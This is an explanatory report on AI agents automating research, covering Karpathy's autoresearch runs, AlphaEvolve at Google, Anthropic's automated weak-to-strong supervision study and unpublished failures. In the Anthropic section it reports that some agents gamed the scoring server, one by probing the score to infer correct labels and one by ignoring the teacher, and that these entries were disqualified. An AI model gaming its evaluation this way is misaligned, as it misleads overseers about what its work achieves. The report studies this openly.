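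VentureBeat reports that the agent completed 126 experiments in one overnight run and lowered the loss by 2.8 percent, from 0.9979 to 0.9697. In another run, on nanochat with eight chips, the agent kept 29 of 276 changes, according to Garry's List. The best-known run lasted two days. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training.

Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a model with twice as many layers and measured how long eight chips needed to train it to the level of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) says the time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours, or by 11 percent.

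The larger model also trained faster with the 20 changes, which would be unlikely if all of them had seemed to help only by chance. It's unclear from this test how many of the 20 were real improvements, and the larger model was still tiny by a frontier lab's standards. On average, each change saved about 0.6 percent of the training time. A researcher would have little reason to spend a day on a gain that small, but an agent can find many of them over a weekend.

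The agent found oversights in code that Karpathy thought he had already tuned well. Among other things, the attention mechanism, the part of the model that compares words with one another, was missing a scaling factor. One group of weights also had no regularisation, a common technique that stops a model from relying too heavily on details of its training data. The remedies were standard, so the pull towards common patterns, which had annoyed Karpathy when he was building nanochat, may have helped here. An agent that notices where a program departs from usual practice can try the usual practice and check whether the loss improves.

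The second task was much less novel than the first. In October 2025, Karpathy wanted thousands of lines of code arranged in his own way, and no number could measure whether an agent had understood his design. In March 2026, the agent started from a working program and had one number to lower. The models had also improved by then, so the two experiences don't show how much of the difference came from better agents and how much from an easier kind of task. Running autoresearch with the agents of October 2025 would help separate these two effects.

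On March 4, a human decision to switch to another training dataset had made a bigger difference, cutting the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, or by 27 percent. An agent working under autoresearch's rules could not have made that switch, because the rules barred it from changing the data.

In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in the code of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model quickly. The time fell again, to 1.65 hours. RepoPilot, a service that summarises code projects, dates this record to March 14. This time some of the useful changes were to the model's architecture, but people had already invented those changes for the speedrun.

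In May, Karpathy joined Anthropic's pretraining team. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that he would help launch a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. His decision suggests he now expects agents to help with the kind of work he had doubted they could do. But he has praised Claude since then as an employee of the company that sells it.

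### AlphaEvolve in Google's own systems

Karpathy's experiments used models that cost less than a hundred dollars to train. Google DeepMind has used a similar loop, called AlphaEvolve, on the systems that run its data centres and train Gemini. The user provides a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an automatic way to score results. Gemini models then rewrite the program repeatedly, building on the versions that score best.

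Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports four uses inside the company.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | How Google checked the result | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rule that assigns jobs to machines in data centres | A simulator using records of past workloads, then measurements in real use | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power |
| The rule that splits up large matrix multiplications in Gemini's training | Running time on Google's own chips | This calculation runs 23% faster, and training takes 1% less time |
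| An arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips | Tests that the circuit still gives correct answers | Removes unnecessary bits |
| Low-level code for attention on graphics chips | Running time, comparison with the original code and review by experts | Up to 32.5% faster |

The scheduling rule passed the hardest test of whether a result holds at scale. It beat the existing rule on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not used, and after Google applied it to all its data centres, measurements confirmed the simulator's prediction. The case is also good evidence that agents can help with work that depends on private context. Gemini could not have learned what Google's workloads look like from public training data, but the simulator could score each proposed rule against them.

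Google reported large savings in labour. According to its announcement, optimising the matrix code used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments, while the accompanying paper, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), puts the earlier effort at several months. Speeding up this code by 23 percent shortened Gemini's training time by only 1 percent, which implies, by Amdahl's law, that the calculation took up only about 5 percent of the training time.

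Even a 1 percent gain is valuable to a company that trains models at Google's scale. But the 0.7 percent saving from the scheduling rule would free less than one machine at a firm with 100 servers. So labs may benefit more than ordinary firms from the same small discovery, even if agents are no better at finding it for labs.

The circuit was a weaker success because Google's other design tools independently found the same simplification later in the process. The following year, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported a more substantial success. Jeff Dean, the lab's chief scientist, described a circuit design as so counterintuitive yet efficient that Google built it into its next generation of chips. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, a task that had taken people months. In Spanner, Google's database system, it reduced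 the extra data written to storage by 20 percent.

Google also had the tool much earlier than other firms. It had been using the scheduling rule for more than a year when it announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, and it was still bringing the system to commercial customers in May 2026. The payments company Klarna has since used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models, so ordinary firms can get similar help.

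The time people spend setting up a problem reduces the gain from using an agent. Google DeepMind says it prepared most of its experiments on open mathematical problems within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which examines how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months refining their goals and scoring. They often discovered a requirement only after AlphaEvolve had produced a solution that violated it. This difference may be because mathematicians can often state exactly what would count as a better answer, while scientists may not know until a bad answer gets a high score.

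### Claude agents on an open alignment problem

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that was closer to open-ended research. It studied weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. This problem is a proxy for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a small model as the teacher and a model with about eight times as many weights as the student. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. They scored each training method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

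gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the student would reach 80 percent if it learned from correct labels. A method that brings the student to 70 percent recovers half of the gap and scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had working versions of the earlier methods, tools for training models, a server that scored their predictions and a forum where they could share findings. Each also received a different, deliberately vague suggestion about where to start. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

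This comparison favours the agents because the people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and spent many more hours on the problem. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked to the scoring server, so they were in effect tuning their methods against the test. Some also cheated. One worked out the correct labels for individual examples by changing its answer and checking whether the score rose. On the mathematics task, another noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and they disqualified the entries they caught.

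The best check was to try the methods on tasks the agents had not worked on. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, still double the best result from the human-tuned methods. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. Overfitting to the first test therefore can't explain the whole result, though a method that works on one task may fail on another.

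The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which could have been due to chance. This is an example of outcome ambiguity, since a gain that small doesn't show whether the method failed or just needed adjusting. Wen and colleagues found that the method depended on the strong model having clear preferences of its own between two answers, and those preferences were too weak on production data. They suspect a better way of asking the model would have helped.

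The trial is also weak evidence about the agents' best work. Anthropic's summary describes the method tested as the most effective one, but according to the technical report, that method had recovered only 0.78 of the gap on the original task, while the best result was 0.97. A stronger test would use several of the top methods in production training, alongside methods that researchers had chosen from the same small experiments.

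### Tuning and invention

Critics often object that the agents in such cases only tune existing systems. In a discussion of hopechong's *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (2026), one commenter wrote that most of the work inspired by autoresearch reinvents hyperparameter tuning, the automatic search for good training settings that researchers have used for years. Another replied that an agent learns from each experiment and can change any part of the code, whereas a conventional search adjusts only the settings someone has listed. The missing scaling factor supports the reply, because such a search would not have found something absent from the code. But Karpathy's agent also did a lot of ordinary tuning.

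The objection that frontier research is too novel for AI assistants would be stronger if human progress came mainly from inventions. METR (2026) examined all 77 records that people and agents had set in the NanoGPT speedrun by March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. A METR researcher, with help from Claude Code, classified each record by where its main idea came from.

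| Source of the idea | Example | Combined speedup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taken directly from a paper or library | Switching to a faster library for attention | 6.7× |
| Adapted with significant changes | Adding shortcut connections from a design called the U-net | 3.0× |
| Invented during the contest | Muon, a new rule for adjusting the weights | 1.6× |

Most of the speedup came from ideas that already existed elsewhere. An agent that can only find, adapt and test known ideas could therefore help a great deal with this kind of research. The table understates the value of invention, though, because an invented method can spread beyond the contest. For example, developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted Muon.

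Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person, and METR judged that none of the four was based on an invented idea. That is weak evidence that agents can't invent. About a third of the records after the first 20 were inventions, so even if agents were as inventive as people, there would be about a 20 percent chance that none of the four was an invention. One of the four agents found a bug that people had missed for months, which kept one of the program's settings from having any effect.

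In other cases, agents have produced new ideas, most clearly AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices. The standard method takes 64 multiplications, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for matrices of complex numbers, which no one had managed in 56 years. To find it, AlphaEvolve redesigned its starting search program. Among other changes, it added random noise so that the search explored more widely, and a penalty that pushed the numbers in a solution towards whole and half values. Techniques like these were already known, but no earlier program had combined them in a way that found the answer.

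Some of the ideas in Anthropic's experiment were also unusual. One method, which the agents named Overlap Density, checks whether the weak teacher's label for an example fits the way the strong model already groups similar examples, then trains only on the half of the data that fits best. It recovered 0.75 of the gap, more than three times the human result. Wen and colleagues called the idea alien, though its individual steps are again standard statistics. Agents also succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

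More recent work has produced much larger gains. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes how Google used teams of agents to improve well-known algorithms for quantum computers. らぼまる's *Google DeepMind、Gemini 4で量子アルゴリズム改善論文を発表* (2026) quotes a 290-fold speedup for one common routine and an 11.8-fold reduction in the computing resources needed for a fusion simulation. It is hard to attribute gains this large to tuning. The project also used Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, so the agents could find out definitively whether a proposed solution was correct.

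Agents can produce new ideas, but they may miss the one a project needs, as Claude Mythos Preview did in Anthropic's rediscovery test.

### Why these problems suited agents

In all these projects, people chose the problem and the agents had an automatic way to tell whether an attempt was better than the last. Attempts were also quick. Each experiment by Karpathy's agent took five minutes, and each training run in Anthropic's study took less than two hours. Anthropic says it deliberately picked a problem "unusually well-suited to automation".

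The same conditions help outside AI labs. Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, ran a version of autoresearch on Liquid, software that the company has used to build web pages for 20 years. Willison reports that about 120 experiments led to 93 saved changes, which together made the software's main job 53 percent faster. Hundreds of people had already worked on the code, but it came with 974 automatic tests and a clear measure of speed. The code's novelty seems to have mattered less than how easily an agent could test its changes.

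Much of a lab's most important research is harder to set up this way. Running 700 five-minute experiments on one chip uses about 58 chip-hours, but 700 experiments that each needed 1,000 chips for a week would use about 118 million. A lab therefore has to let agents search on small models and hope that their findings carry over to larger ones, as they did in Karpathy's test but not in the trial on Sonnet 4. Wen and colleagues add that production work also has vaguer goals, such as a method's fit with the hardware and existing systems.

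Anthropic argues that agents could partly make up for weak research taste by running many inexpensive experiments, including ones a more discerning researcher would have ruled out. People still improved the agents' choices considerably. When the nine agents had no suggestions about where to start, they soon converged on similar ideas, and their best score was about three times the human result, compared with four times when they had suggestions. The researchers also found that checking the agents' ideas took far less time than inventing them would have, which would mean that this part of the work went faster even though people had to verify everything.

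### Failures that nobody publishes

Published cases make agents look more reliable than they are. Suppose 40 teams each give agents a research problem and four get a result worth announcing. Someone reading the four announcements would see only successes, although agents failed for the other 36 teams. Karpathy's figures show that about 680 of 700 experiments failed within one successful project, but they don't show how many similar projects failed.

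The companies also have commercial reasons to choose favorable examples. Google Cloud, which sells access to AlphaEvolve, quotes customers that report substantial gains, such as the developer Kuro Games, and is unlikely to quote customers that gained nothing. Schmid, who is enthusiastic about autoresearch, points out that the early examples were small and that none was a controlled study.

Google DeepMind's work on mathematics is more informative because it reports results for a whole set of problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution on about 75 percent of more than 50 open problems and improved on it in 20 percent. These rates apply only to problems that Google and the mathematicians it consulted considered suitable. The unsuccessful trial on Sonnet 4 is similarly useful because Anthropic could have published the score of 0.97 without reporting that trial.

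Human research has this bias too. The speedrun's history, for instance, omits attempts by people or agents that failed to beat the best time. A lab could get a fairer estimate by listing in advance the problems it plans to give agents, then reporting every outcome and the computing power and human time each one took. Agents would make such a report easier to compile because they log every failed experiment as they work.
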